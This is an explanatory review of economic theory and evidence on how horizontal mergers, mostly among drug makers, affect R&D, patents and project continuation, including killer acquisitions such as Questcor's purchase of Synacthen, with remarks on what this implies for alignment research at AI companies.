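# What mergers do to corporate R&amp;D and long-horizon research, and what that implies for AI alignment research

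## What could a merger do to research, and how is the effect measured?

A merger combines two companies into one. In an acquisition, one company (the acquirer) buys another (the target) and takes control of its staff, patents and laboratories. Economists tend to call both "mergers". A horizontal merger joins companies that sell or are developing competing products, such as two makers of heart drugs, but not a drug maker and its supplier of glass vials. Competition authorities watch horizontal mergers most closely because each one removes a competitor, and for a long time they looked mainly at prices. Haucap and Stiebale's (2023) review for the European Commission, *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, describes how officials have also come to worry about innovation, though they have much weaker tools for predicting how a merger will affect it.

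Companies usually report research and development (R&D) as a single figure, but it covers two activities. Research is the search for new knowledge, and it may not find any. Development turns something already known into a product. In the drug industry, which supplies most of the evidence on mergers, research lasts roughly until chemists have a promising compound, and development is the long series of safety tests and clinical trials that follows. Long-horizon research is research that will pay off, if at all, many years after the spending.

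Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable. Many of the people who do it work at the companies that build the most capable systems, so the effect of mergers on corporate research matters for alignment too. There is no large sample of AI mergers to study, so the measured evidence comes from drug makers, with smaller studies of industries such as disk drives and medical devices.

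### Why theory gives no single answer

*Horizontal Mergers and Innovation* (Jullien and Lefouili, 2018) distinguishes two opposing effects of a merger on research. In its example, two companies sell similar products and are both trying to develop the next generation. A company that succeeds alone has the market to itself, but it has to compete if its rival succeeds too, so each company's success takes sales from the other. Separate companies ignore the sales their rival loses, while a merged company bears that loss itself, which weakens its incentive to do research. The merged company also faces less price competition, so anything it discovers will sell for more, which strengthens the incentive.

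Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that market power encourages innovation by letting companies keep the rewards. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist already earning good profits gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, which economists call the replacement effect. Lefouili and Madio (2025), in *Mergers and Investments*, a review of the recent literature, point out that the two claims are compatible because Arrow's is about competition before the innovation and Schumpeter's is about competition after it. A merger changes competition at both stages.

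A merger also affects research in ways that have little to do with prices. A merged company with two teams on the same problem will often close one. The loss to research depends on whether the teams were taking different approaches, and some models that Lefouili and Madio review predict a narrower range of projects after a merger. Integrating the two companies also uses up cash and managers' attention that might have gone to the laboratories.

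Other effects favour research. The most important is probably the spillover, the benefit a company's research brings to others, including rivals who read its patents and build on them. A company that cannot keep this benefit will spend too little on research. If it merges with a rival, the merged company keeps part of the benefit. Lefouili and Madio describe a version of this in which two companies do not know whether a line of research can work. Each can learn from watching the other, so each is tempted to wait. A merger removes that temptation, and the first discovery comes sooner.

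Pooled money matters most for small companies. *The impact of pharmaceutical M&A on innovation* (Cattivelli, Cojoc and colleagues, 2024), a review by economists at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, cites estimates that bringing one drug to market takes 10 to 15 years and costs over $2.5 billion, a sum few small firms can raise from outside investors. As an example of shared know-how, the review describes the merger of the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn with Monsanto. Pharmacia & Upjohn gained access to the technology behind Monsanto's painkiller Celebrex, and brought genomics expertise that Monsanto had not applied to its own drugs. After the merger, research projects grew larger and lead times shortened.

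### Two models and the assumption between them

*A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) presents the model cited most often for the pessimistic view. In it, n companies with one laboratory each try to discover the same new product. More effort raises a laboratory's chance of success, w, at an increasing cost. A company that succeeds alone wins a prize of 1. If exactly two succeed, each gets a smaller prize δ, at most one half. If three or more succeed, competition reduces the prize to zero.

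Now companies 1 and 2 merge. Before, laboratory 1 could earn δ by succeeding alongside laboratory 2. Afterwards a second success inside the same company adds nothing, because the company already has the product. The expected reward for extra effort therefore falls by

δ × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻²

which is the shared prize, times the chance that the sister laboratory succeeds, times the chance that all n − 2 outsiders fail. So the merged company puts less effort into each laboratory. The outsiders respond by trying harder, and total effort across the industry falls only if the industry has few enough companies (the threshold is 30 in the authors' worked example). Consumers lose either way, partly because two discoveries that would have competed now belong to one seller. The model leaves out spillovers, shared know-how and every other efficiency, as Federico and colleagues state.

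It also has the merged company run both laboratories at equal effort. Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, showed that this step needs an extra condition. Two laboratories pursuing the same discovery may both succeed, and the second success is wasted. Putting all the money into one laboratory avoids that waste, but returns diminish as spending there rises. The even split is best only if they diminish fast enough that the probability of failure is a log-convex function of spending, meaning that each further dollar cuts the remaining chance of failure by a smaller percentage than the dollar before. Where the opposite holds, the merged company does better to close one laboratory and put all the money into the other.

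Their simplest worked case has only two companies, which merge into a monopoly. A laboratory's chance of success is the square root of its spending, so spending 1 guarantees success. If the discovery is worth 1, each separate company spends 0.16 and has a 40% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. After the merger, each laboratory gets 0.11 and the joint chance drops to 56%, which is the result of Federico and colleagues. If the discovery is worth 3, each separate company spends 0.73 and the joint chance is 98%. The merged company closes one laboratory, spends 1 on the other and is certain to succeed. Total spending falls from 1.47 to 1. Someone looking only at budgets would see a closed laboratory and a cut of nearly a third, although the discovery became slightly more likely.

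Denicolò and Polo's algebra is correct, and the even split does need the condition, but it is less clear how often the condition fails in practice. In their example, it fails only when each laboratory would be more likely than not to succeed if effort were split evenly. That may be true in the late stages of a well-understood project, but it is a poor description of research that is unlikely to succeed whatever anyone spends. For such research, the even split, with its lower effort, seems the better guess. Denicolò and Polo add that a merger is more likely to help when the two projects tend to succeed or fail together, and less likely when one tends to succeed where the other fails.

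The dispute had financial stakes. In 2017 the European Commission cleared the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont on condition that DuPont sell major parts of its pesticide business, including almost all of its global R&D organisation. Denicolò and Polo say the theory behind the first model played a major role in that decision. Federico and Langus worked at the Commission when they published the model. The consultancy Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie sponsored the project that led to Denicolò and Polo's paper.

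Later work has mostly widened the range of possible answers. Federico, Langus and Valletti, in *Horizontal mergers and product innovation*, use a fuller model in which the merged company can coordinate the prices of two products. This encourages innovation, but in their simulations the discouraging effect is stronger. Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, noticed that in both of the 2017–18 models of discovery, a company earns nothing if its research fails. Most real companies have existing products to fall back on. Once the model allows for that, whether a merger raises or lowers research can depend on how likely innovation was before the merger, and therefore on how costly research is. Two of their results are firmer. If a merger leaves prices unchanged and brings no other gains, research effort falls, because only the discouraging effect is left. If each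 half of the merged company can use the other's research effort to improve its own, the merger becomes more likely to raise research in every case they consider.

### What can be counted, and what escapes

With theory this open, the question becomes one of measurement, and every available measure misses something.

R&D spending is the easiest measure to find because listed companies publish it, but it is a poor guide to what the research produced. As the worked case above shows, saving money on duplicate laboratories and abandoning a promising programme look identical in the accounts. The total also usually doesn't separate research from development, so a company can shift money from early research to late trials without changing the figure.

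R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales, makes large and small companies comparable, but it doesn't change when spending and sales fall by the same proportion. Suppose a company has sales of 500 and spends 100 on R&D, and some years after a merger has sales of 400 and spends 80. Its R&D budget has fallen by a fifth, but its R&D intensity is still 20%.

Patents come closer to measuring results, but they mark early discoveries, most of which never become products, and companies also file them to obstruct rivals. Economists often count the later patents that cite each one to roughly gauge its importance. The number of patents and the citations per patent can move in opposite directions. Lefouili and Madio describe a study of two disk-drive mergers in 2012. After the mergers, R&D spending rose, patents fell and citations per patent rose, perhaps because the companies had stopped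 duplicating work and filing defensively. In another study, of medical devices and photographic equipment, merged companies filed more patents, but the patents had less impact.

Project continuation works well as a measure for drugs because databases follow each compound from stage to stage, so researchers can check whether a project that changed owners kept advancing. They cannot see projects that nobody started, and a halted project may have been a bad one. Cattivelli and colleagues suggest that an acquirer with experience in the same disease may spot a bad project sooner. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, 2025) instead compares drug launches, which are closer to what patients care about but come a decade or so after the research.

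Publications are the natural measure of corporate science, the research that company employees publish in journals or at conferences. The number of papers may fall after a merger because scientists are doing less research or because new managers have tightened the rules on what staff may publish, and outsiders can't tell which.

Almost all of these measures miss work that produces neither patents nor papers. Much alignment research is like this, such as a test that engineers run on a model before release, or a change to how they train it, that the company keeps to itself. Its funding is included in a single R&D total, and there is no public database of abandoned projects. Outsiders have to rely on cruder signs, such as how many people the team employs, who has left, and what former employees report about its budget and computing power. We could learn very little about this work from a finding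 that patents held up after mergers.

### Companies in trouble merge more often

Even with a perfect measure of research, a merger's effect would be hard to isolate, because companies that merge differ from companies that do not. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2004), in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, studied drug and biotechnology firms between 1988 and 2001 and found that large ones tended to merge when their patents were about to expire and they had few new drugs coming. Patent protection lasts on average about 12 years after a drug's approval, and within a year of its end, generic copies account for more than 80% of prescriptions. A few drugs often bring in half of a company's revenue or more, and large drug companies pay for R&D almost entirely out of current earnings, so a company with expiring patents and few new drugs is likely to cut research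 whether it merges or not. Many small firms sold because they were running out of money.

Danzon and colleagues estimated each firm's propensity score, the probability that it would merge given its prior finances and products. Firms with high scores later had slower growth in sales, staff and R&D whether or not they merged. Simply comparing merged firms with other firms would have made the merger look responsible for that slowdown.

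An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. An acquirer spends 70 a year on R&D and its target spends 30. Three years after the merger, the combined company spends 80 a year.

| R&D spending | Year before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged company (acquirer plus target) | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Average company in the industry | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Matched companies that did not merge | 100 | 85 | −15 |

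Leaving out the target makes a cut look like a rise, because it compares the merged company's 80 with the acquirer's own 70. Adding the two companies together before the merger gives a loss of 20. The industry average is a poor comparison because the average company did not have patents about to expire. Using it gives a loss of 30, since other companies were growing. The third row shows companies that did have patents about to expire, and had similar sales and prospects, but stayed independent. They lost 15. Subtracting their change from the merged company's gives −20 − (−15) = −5, the estimated effect of the merger.

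This double subtraction is called difference-in-differences, and the companies in the third row are a matched control group. Researchers usually pick them by propensity score, pairing each merged company with one that was about as likely to merge but did not. The method assumes that the merged company would have followed the same trend as its matches without the merger, which nobody can check directly. Similar trends in the years before the merger make this more believable, but they don't rule out the influence of something missing from the data, such as a drug trial that managers privately knew was failing.

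Using rivals as controls is also a problem because a merger may affect them too. In the model of Federico and colleagues, rivals raise their effort, which would make the merged company's cut look larger than it was. By contrast, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, found that among European drug makers, patenting and R&D fell at non-merging rivals as well. In the invented example, suppose the merger caused 10 of the 15 that the matched companies lost. Without it they would have ended at 95, so the true effect on the merged company would be −15, three times the estimate.

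Nearly all of these studies have two other weaknesses. Competition authorities block or modify the mergers they consider most harmful, so the mergers left to study are probably less harmful than those companies propose. The studies also stop early. According to Cattivelli and colleagues, recent pharmaceutical studies generally follow companies for three to five years after a merger, while a new compound takes on average nearly three years to reach its first test in people and nearly eight more to get through clinical development.

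## Do merged companies spend less on R&amp;D and patent less?

Most studies of horizontal mergers find that merged companies spend less on R&D and patent less, and that patents fall further than spending. The evidence is clearest for drug makers. Studies of other industries are more mixed, and several recent studies report gains.

### Two studies of large drug mergers

*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) examined mergers between the largest drug makers from 1988 to 2004. The 2006 working paper behind it, *Mergers and Innovation*, lists 27 of them and explains the method. The sample includes every drug company, except makers of generics, whose stock market value passed $1 billion at some point in those years. For each merger, Ornaghi added together the R&D and patents of the acquirer and target in the year before, then tracked how the total changed in the merger year and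 the three years after it. Because drug companies take out many patents, the working paper also counts "important" patents, those in the top two-fifths of their year by citations received.

R&D spending, patents and important patents all fell in the merger year and in each of the next three. Haucap and Stiebale report that the average fall in the published article was more than 25% for patents and about 6% for R&D spending, which means about a fifth fewer patents per dollar. Ornaghi also found that the merged companies did worse than firms that had been about as likely to merge. The sample is small, though, and the working paper's patent records end in 2002, so its patent estimates exclude the mergers of 2003 and 2004, including Sanofi's purchase of Aventis.

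Danzon and colleagues, by contrast, had found that large drug makers that merged changed their R&D about as much as similar firms that did not. Ornaghi points to a difference in timing. Danzon and colleagues measured changes from the first year after the merger to the second, and from the second to the third. That method needs only the acquirer's accounts, which allows a bigger sample, but it misses any cut made in the merger year or the year after. As Ornaghi says, managers who complete a merger in January are unlikely to wait until the second year to cut duplicate research. This criticism seems right to me, although some of the cuts Ornaghi's method picks up may be one-off savings on buildings and libraries that did little harm to research.

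Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale studied 65 European drug mergers from 1991 to 2007. They identified the merging companies' rivals from the European Commission's published reports on the mergers it reviews, which describe the markets in which the two companies compete. They compared the merging companies, and separately the rivals, with similar firms that no merger had affected. R&D and patenting declined in both groups. Within four years, patenting had fallen by more than 40% at the merged companies and by 25% at their rivals, according to Haucap and Stiebale.

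These numbers have changed between versions. Fierce Pharma, in *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*, reported an earlier set, with a fall of just over 30% for the merged companies and just over 20% for rivals. The direction has stayed the same, but the size is uncertain. Regulators may also have added to the measured fall. The Commission often clears a merger on condition that the company sells a research programme. For example, it made Novartis give up two cancer drugs before buying GlaxoSmithKline's cancer business. The new owner then holds the programme's later patents, so the merged company's count drops even if the research carries on.

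Both studies find the largest declines where the two companies already patented in the same technology fields. In Ornaghi's data, the decline was smaller where the companies' existing products overlapped, perhaps because stronger sales gave the merged company more cash for research. Haucap and colleagues also find that the declines are concentrated in markets with high R&D intensity. Companies that train the largest AI models spend heavily on research and work on many of the same problems, so these results are more relevant to them than an average across all industries.

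Companies also tend to choose merger partners that lead to the largest research losses. Ornaghi compared each acquirer's actual target with all the other drug makers it could have bought that year, using six measures of similarity in patents and products. The actual target was more similar to the acquirer on every measure. The closer the two companies' technology was, the worse the merged company performed, even though managers may expect similar laboratories to share ideas and costs.

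### Why would rivals cut research too?

The decline at rivals is surprising because the simple model of Federico and colleagues predicts that rivals will try harder to innovate. The opposite could happen in several ways.

One is that rivals give up a race they expect to lose. Only the first company to find a compound gets the patent, so a company that has fallen far behind has little reason to keep spending. Two middling laboratories can move into a commanding lead by merging. Ornaghi tested this with patent citations, since later patents should cite a field's existing patents less often if rivals abandon the field after a merger. Ornaghi found signs of this only in fields where both the acquirer and the target had been active, where the merger would have changed the race most. But the count seems to include citations by the merged company itself, which was also patenting less, so the drop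 may not come only from rivals. Ornaghi also cites a 1994 study by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, which found that research spending was only weakly correlated across drug makers once common shocks were removed. That suggests they don't watch each other as closely as this explanation assumes.

In Haucap and colleagues' model, a merger affects research through sales. A better product lets a company charge more per unit, so it is worth more to a company that sells more units. After a merger the remaining companies may sell more, which encourages research. But competition is also weaker, so a better product wins fewer customers from others, which discourages research. How many extra customers rivals gain depends on the target, and when a strong company buys a weak one with few customers, they gain very few. In industries where research is expensive relative to its returns, the discouraging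 effect then outweighs the encouraging one, and rivals cut back on research.

Haucap and Stiebale mention a third possibility, that a merged company pools its patents or files new ones to keep others out of a field.

Another possible explanation is that the merger has no effect on rivals. Rivals are defined as companies working on the same diseases as the merging companies, while most control firms work on different ones. If a field is running out of promising ideas, everyone in it will patent less, and some companies may merge because of it. Matching companies on size and past patents would not correct for this. I therefore put less weight on the result for rivals than on the result for the merged companies, although both point in the same direction.

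### Other industries

Szücs's working paper *M&A and R&D* (2011) covers 265 acquirers and 133 targets from 25 countries and 38 broad industries between 1990 and 2009. Their mergers were large enough to require notice to the European Commission or the US Federal Trade Commission. A quarter of the observations were in chemicals, a category that includes drugs. Szücs built separate control groups for acquirers and targets and followed both for up to six years.

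The targets' R&D budgets grew more slowly than those of matched firms in each of the first five years, by 4 to 10 percentage points a year. Over five years, gaps of that size would leave a target's budget about a third below that of its matches. Acquirers showed no reliable difference in the first two years. In the best-balanced comparison, a clear gap appeared only in the fifth year, although comparisons with the other two control groups showed one from the third year.

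There are two reasons to be careful with the result for targets. First, a target's R&D budget can shrink because its laboratories move to the acquirer, where the same people do the same research. Acquirers' R&D growth jumped to almost 25% in the merger year, which Szücs attributes to assets moving over from the target. Szücs left that year out of the estimates, but laboratories may have kept moving in later years. Second, a target publishes accounts only if it survives as a separate company, so the data omit targets that the acquirer absorbed completely. Their research could have fared better or worse.

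Szücs also found that R&D intensity, the ratio of R&D to sales, fell after mergers. Among acquirers it went from 7.5% one year after the merger to 4.6% five years later, and among targets from about 13% before the merger to 7%. Szücs reads both declines as signs of a weaker incentive to innovate. That conclusion is too strong for acquirers, because their R&D grew about as fast as that of matched firms in most years. If their R&D intensity fell faster than the matched firms', their sales must have grown faster. For example, an acquirer whose R&D rises from 75 to 90 while its sales rise from 1,000 to 1,957 spends a fifth more on research, but its R&D intensity falls from 7.5% to 4.6%. The decline may still matter to someone who thinks a bigger company should do proportionally more research, but it doesn't show that any laboratory had its funding cut.

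Other studies across industries have found mixed results. Szücs lists a 1991 study of corporate restructuring by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who worked on US manufacturing, among those that found mostly insignificant effects. A study of 2,624 high-tech acquirers found that R&D intensity fell in the first year after a merger and rose again by the third. A study of 123 French companies bought by foreign ones found higher R&D budgets three years later.

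Haucap and Stiebale review some of the positive findings and argue that most of these studies mix horizontal mergers with purchases of suppliers, customers and companies in unrelated businesses, which don't remove a competitor. Saeed Moshiri and Mahdiyeh Entezarkheir, for example, found that US manufacturers innovated more after merging, but could not distinguish between types of merger. The argument works less well against Jan Bena and Kai Li, who found in 2014 that the gains were larger when the two companies' technologies overlapped, the reverse of the result for drugs. An older study of chemical companies by Gautam Ahuja and Riitta Katila may reconcile these results. They found that acquirers patented less when the two companies' knowledge was either very similar or very different, so some overlap may help while near-duplication hurts.

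An unpublished 2022 paper by Giovanni Morzenti, covered in the review, studies a 2000 rule change in the United States that exempted hundreds of smaller mergers from notification to the authorities. Morzenti compared exempt mergers with those that still required notification, using the text of patents to identify which companies were close competitors. The exempt mergers led to about 30% less patenting. Companies did not choose when the rules changed, so this result is less likely to reflect struggling companies merging more often. However, it covers only mergers that regulators don't review, and companies planning a harmful merger have the most to gain from avoiding review.

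### Studies that find gains

In *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (2022), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bonaimé and Wang counted applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead of patents, because companies file some patents only to obstruct rivals. Their main sample consists of 202 deals between 2013 and 2019. They paired each acquirer with a company that had been about as likely to make an acquisition. A University of Arizona centre for healthcare management helped fund the work.

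Applications rose 31% more at acquirers than at their matches, measured over the three years before and after the merger. All of the increase came from follow-on applications, mostly to change a drug's label or manufacturing process. First-time applications, which include those for new molecules, didn't rise. Because new drugs take so long to develop, Bonaimé and Wang repeated the analysis for 1990 to 2020 and followed companies for ten years after a merger. They again found no increase in applications for new drugs, and the increase in follow-on applications disappeared.

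This result differs from that of Haucap and colleagues mostly because the two studies measure different things. Bonaimé and Wang point to the different samples, periods and measures, and note that the European study left out purchases of small biotechnology firms. Their comparison also seems to count only the acquirer's applications before the merger, not the target's. An acquirer takes over the label paperwork for the target's drugs, which could produce some of the 31% without any innovation. By the same logic, a flat count of new drugs is a worse result than it appears when the company has just bought another company's projects.

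In a 2025 study, Al-Chanati and five colleagues at Cornerstone Research reported a larger gain. They tracked 33,099 drug projects begun between 1995 and 2024 to see how many reached the US market. They counted a drug as novel if the FDA had granted it one of its faster reviews, which are for drugs that may meet an unmet need or substantially improve on existing treatment. They called a buyer "large" if it had already launched at least one drug.

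| Drug projects | Number | Launched | Launched as novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not acquired during development | 31,955 | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Acquired during development | 1,144 | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| Small firm's project, bought by a large firm | 435 | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| Small firm's project, bought by another small firm | 424 | 3.3% | 1.2% |

Al-Chanati and colleagues estimate that 5.9% of acquired projects launch, against 3.9% of the rest, after adjusting for the disease, the type of drug, the year the project began and some other characteristics. They don't adjust for how far the project had got. This is a serious omission, because a project has to survive long enough for someone to buy it, and the comparison group includes all the compounds that failed in their first year. By estimates they cite, about 12% of drugs entering the first stage of human trials win approval, compared with about 20% of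 those entering the second. Being one stage further along could therefore explain the whole adjusted gap.

The comparison between large and small buyers is better. All the projects started at small firms and were then bought, and the adjustment now includes each project's age at purchase. Projects bought by large firms still launched about three times as often as those bought by small firms. Al-Chanati and colleagues take this as evidence that large firms supply money and expertise that small ones lack. They acknowledge that large firms might instead be better at choosing projects that will succeed. To try to rule this out, they look only at projects bought within three years of starting, when success is hard to predict. Among these projects the gap is smaller but still large, at 7.1% against 2.9%. I find this fairly persuasive evidence that large buyers help some small firms' projects, although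 an experienced buyer could surely see some warning signs within three years.

The numbers behind the ratios are small. Fourteen of the projects bought by small firms launched, and five of those were novel. In another test, projects bought by large firms were reportedly nearly 24 times as likely as those bought by small firms to launch with a new mechanism of action (a new way of working in the body). The rate for small buyers in that test was 0.236%, or one project out of 424.

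Even if the effect is real, it is compatible with Ornaghi's findings. Ornaghi studied large companies buying other large companies, while this result depends on small firms that had never launched a drug. Al-Chanati and colleagues also use a different unit of analysis, the project that changed hands, so they would not notice if the buyer dropped two of its own projects to pay for it.

*Mergers, Industries, and Innovation* (Kulick and Card, 2023) makes the broadest claim, that each merger goes with an extra $299 million to $436 million of R&D in its industry over the next three to four years. Kulick and Card worked at the consultancy NERA, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, sponsored the study. They combined government counts of merger filings with survey data on R&D in 12 industries from 2008 to 2020, and on patent applications in 16 industries up to 2018. Their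 estimate removes fixed differences between industries and trends common to all of them. They also found that past mergers help to predict current R&D even after accounting for past R&D, which is known as a Granger test.

The estimate is too large to be the effect of mergers. Multiplying it by the 31 merger filings a year in the average industry in the R&D sample gives $9.3 billion to $13.5 billion a year, which is between a third and a half of the average industry's R&D spending. In 2008 a deal had to be worth only $63.1 million to require a filing, so a deal near that size would have to generate several times its own value in research. A more likely explanation is that something else drives both mergers and R&D. When a technology takes off, companies buy each other and also spend more on research, and the purchases can come first because they are quicker to arrange. A Granger test cannot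 tell this apart from a real effect. Kulick and Card warn that their results don't show that a policy leading to more mergers would increase innovation. Their data also combine horizontal mergers with every other kind, and include rivals and start-ups, so the study gives little evidence about what happens inside a merged company.

### What does a fall in patents mean?

Even in the best-designed studies, a drop in patents could mean that the merged company discovered less, stopped duplicating work, or changed what it chooses to patent.

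Ending duplicate research is probably the smallest reason merged companies patent less. If two laboratories are chasing the same compound, only one of them gets the patent, so closing the other saves a lot of money and loses few patents. Ending duplication should therefore cut spending by more than patents. But Ornaghi found that patents fell by more than 25% and R&D by 6%. Ending duplication may well account for much of the drop in R&D.

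A change in filing habits is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in patents. Rivals in the same field have reason to file defensive patents against each other, and that reason disappears when they merge. The timing fits, since patents fell in the merger year itself, and patents filed that year usually rest on earlier work. Scientists waiting to hear whether they still have a job may also be slow to write up their inventions. However, important patents fell too, and a company cutting back on filings would presumably still file those. This evidence is weaker than it looks because importance is measured by citations. If rivals leave a field after a merger, as Ornaghi suspects, there will be fewer later patents to cite earlier ones, and equally good work will score lower.

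A newer estimate helps a little in separating stricter patent filing from lost research. ProMarket's *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (2026) follows inventors at acquired drug companies, and finds that those who stayed produced about 11% fewer patents than comparable inventors elsewhere, while those who moved produced about 30% fewer. A stricter filing policy would apply to everyone who stayed, so if the samples are comparable, it could explain a fall of roughly 11% at most, compared with the 25% to 40% in the company-level studies. Some of the 11% is probably lost research. The rest of the company-level fall would have to come from departures, and from hiring and projects that never happened.

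## Do acquirers buy rivals in order to stop their projects?

Research can shrink after a merger without anyone intending it, but a company may also buy a rival's project to stop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gave these purchases their name and estimated how common they are among drug makers. It begins with a case that ended in a $100 million settlement.

### Questcor and Synacthen

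In 2001 the drug company Questcor bought the rights to Acthar, which treats infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder in babies. Acthar was the only drug on sale in the United States whose active ingredient was the hormone ACTH. Questcor raised the price from $40 a vial to more than $34,000, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general.

The only other ACTH drug in the world was Novartis's Synacthen Depot. When Novartis offered the US rights for sale, the drug company Retrophin bid $16 million. Questcor won them in June 2013 with a bid of $135 million, according to BioWorld's report on the lawsuit that Retrophin later filed, but did not develop the drug. Other companies had also bid, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, alleged that they wanted to develop Synacthen and planned to sell it well below Acthar's price, according to Corporate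 Crime Reporter's *Mallinckrodt to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Monopoly Charges*.

Questcor said it had wanted Synacthen for diseases that Acthar did not treat. The FTC suggested that this was a pretext, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary of the case, *Mallinckrodt Pays $100 Million in One of FTC’s Last Antitrust Actions* (2017). In the FTC's view, the two drugs were so similar that Questcor could have tried Acthar for those diseases instead. In January 2017 Mallinckrodt, which had since bought Questcor, settled the case by agreeing to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another company. Mallinckrodt said it strongly disagreed with the allegations, BioPharma Dive reported, and no court ruled on them.

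Questcor paid more than eight times what Retrophin had offered for Synacthen. Retrophin could earn only what the drug would bring in, while Questcor would also protect its sales of Acthar. We would expect a large gap between the two bids if Questcor was paying to keep a rival out, but the gap doesn't prove that motive, since Questcor may have seen uses for the drug that Retrophin did not.

In 2009 the FTC challenged a similar deal before it closed. Thoratec had a U.S. monopoly on an implanted pump for patients with severe heart failure and had agreed to pay $282 million for HeartWare, which was testing a competing pump.

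### When does it pay to buy a project and shut it down?

Cunningham and colleagues' model has an entrepreneur with one unfinished project and at least one incumbent that already sells a product. First, the incumbent decides whether to buy the project. Then whoever owns it decides whether to pay the remaining development cost, k. Finally, the project succeeds or fails, and the companies compete on price. An owner who stops early can still sell what is left, such as the patents, for a liquidation value, L. So an owner goes ahead if

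success probability × profit gain − k ≥ L

The highest cost an owner will accept is therefore the success probability times the profit gain, minus L. This threshold is kE for the entrepreneur and kA for the acquirer.

Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars. Either owner has a 50% chance of success, k is 100 and L is 20. An entrepreneur who succeeds goes from earning nothing to earning 300. The incumbent already earns 200 from its existing drug and would earn 420 from selling both, so its gain is only 220. The thresholds are

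kE = 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130

kA = 0.5 × 220 − 20 = 90

At a cost of 100, the entrepreneur would develop the drug and the incumbent would not. The incumbent gains less because some of the new drug's customers would otherwise have bought its existing drug, which is known as Arrow's replacement effect.

The replacement effect explains why an incumbent might neglect a project it owned, but not why it would buy one. The model also needs the efficiency effect, which the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described in 1982. An incumbent has a strong incentive to buy the rights to an invention to keep a competitor from using it. Suppose a successful entrepreneur would cut the incumbent's profit from 200 to 100. The entrepreneur will sell for 50, which is what the project is worth to her (0.5 × 300 − 100). The incumbent has three choices.

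| Incumbent's choice | Calculation | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the entrepreneur alone | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 | 150 |
| Buy the project and develop it | 200 + 0.5 × 220 − 100 − 50 | 160 |
| Buy the project and shut it down | 200 + 20 − 50 | 170 |

Shutting the project down is the most profitable option. Cunningham and colleagues compare the first and last rows using two amounts. The incumbent avoids a 50% chance of losing 100, which is worth 50. It pays 50 for a live project and recovers only 20, so it gives up 30. Because 50 exceeds 30, the two companies together end up 20 better off. Patients lose both the chance of a new drug and the lower prices that competition would have brought.

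The result depends on the numbers falling in a fairly narrow range. If the remaining cost were 80, the incumbent would develop the drug itself, and if it were 140, the entrepreneur would abandon the drug too, so the acquisition would not be what stopped it. The incumbent would also choose to develop if its chance of success were 55% instead of 50%, and many buyers have better laboratories and more experience with clinical trials than a start-up does. Cunningham and colleagues show that killer acquisitions can still occur when the acquirer is the better developer, but only if its advantage is small enough for the replacement effect to outweigh it.

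The model also predicts that killing projects should be most common where incumbents face little competition and their patents are far from expiring. In a crowded market, a new drug takes customers from many companies, so each incumbent has less to lose. An incumbent whose patent is about to expire has little to protect, because generic copies will soon take its profits anyway. If several incumbents would benefit from stopping the same project, each would prefer that another paid for it, but the chance that at least one of them buys still rises with their number.

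The model takes the entrepreneur's idea as given, so it leaves out how the prospect of selling to an incumbent might encourage people to start such projects.

### What happened to 16,000 drug projects

To test the model, Cunningham and colleagues tracked projects across changes of ownership using Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that records a drug's milestones whoever owns it. Their sample covers 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Acquirers bought 22% of these projects. About a quarter of those overlapped with the acquirer's own work, meaning the acquirer already had a drug or project aimed at the same disease through the same biological mechanism. For example, a new blood-pressure drug that blocks calcium channels overlaps with a buyer's existing calcium-channel blocker, but not with its other blood-pressure drugs.

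Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a project, so Cunningham and colleagues recorded whether each project showed any activity, such as a new trial or patent application, in a given year. They then compared how activity changed after overlapping and non-overlapping purchases, allowing for each project's age, disease and mechanism, and for any other fixed characteristics.

A project had a 17.5% chance of showing activity in a given year after a non-overlapping purchase, and a 13.4% chance after an overlapping one. That gap of 4.1 percentage points gives the paper's main result, that overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue. The two groups had shown no reliable difference in the three years before purchase, so the acquirers don't seem to have been buying projects that were already slowing down.

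Most of the gap came from projects that never showed any activity again. About 71% of acquired projects showed no further activity even when the buyer had no competing drug, and overlap raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

The decline was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, as the model predicts. In those markets, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to show activity than other acquired projects. Cunningham and colleagues found no decline in markets with more competing drugs, although the difference between the two kinds of market was only marginally significant. The evidence on patents is weaker. In one version of the analysis, projects fared much better when the acquirer's own patent was within five years of expiring, but in another the difference was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the method and comes from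 a small sample.

They also found that companies were more likely to buy projects that overlapped with their own. When they compared actual buyers with randomly chosen companies, overlap made a purchase almost four times as likely. But large companies have more drugs and so overlap with more acquisition targets. When they compared buyers with companies that had similar numbers of projects, the estimated effect of overlap was less than a third as large.

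### Signs of intent

The best evidence that some buyers acted deliberately comes from the US rules on reporting mergers. Drug companies could usually avoid review by keeping a deal's price below $200 million, a limit that rises with the economy. Among deals within 5% of the limit, Cunningham and colleagues found that those between companies with overlapping drugs clustered just below it, while other deals did not.

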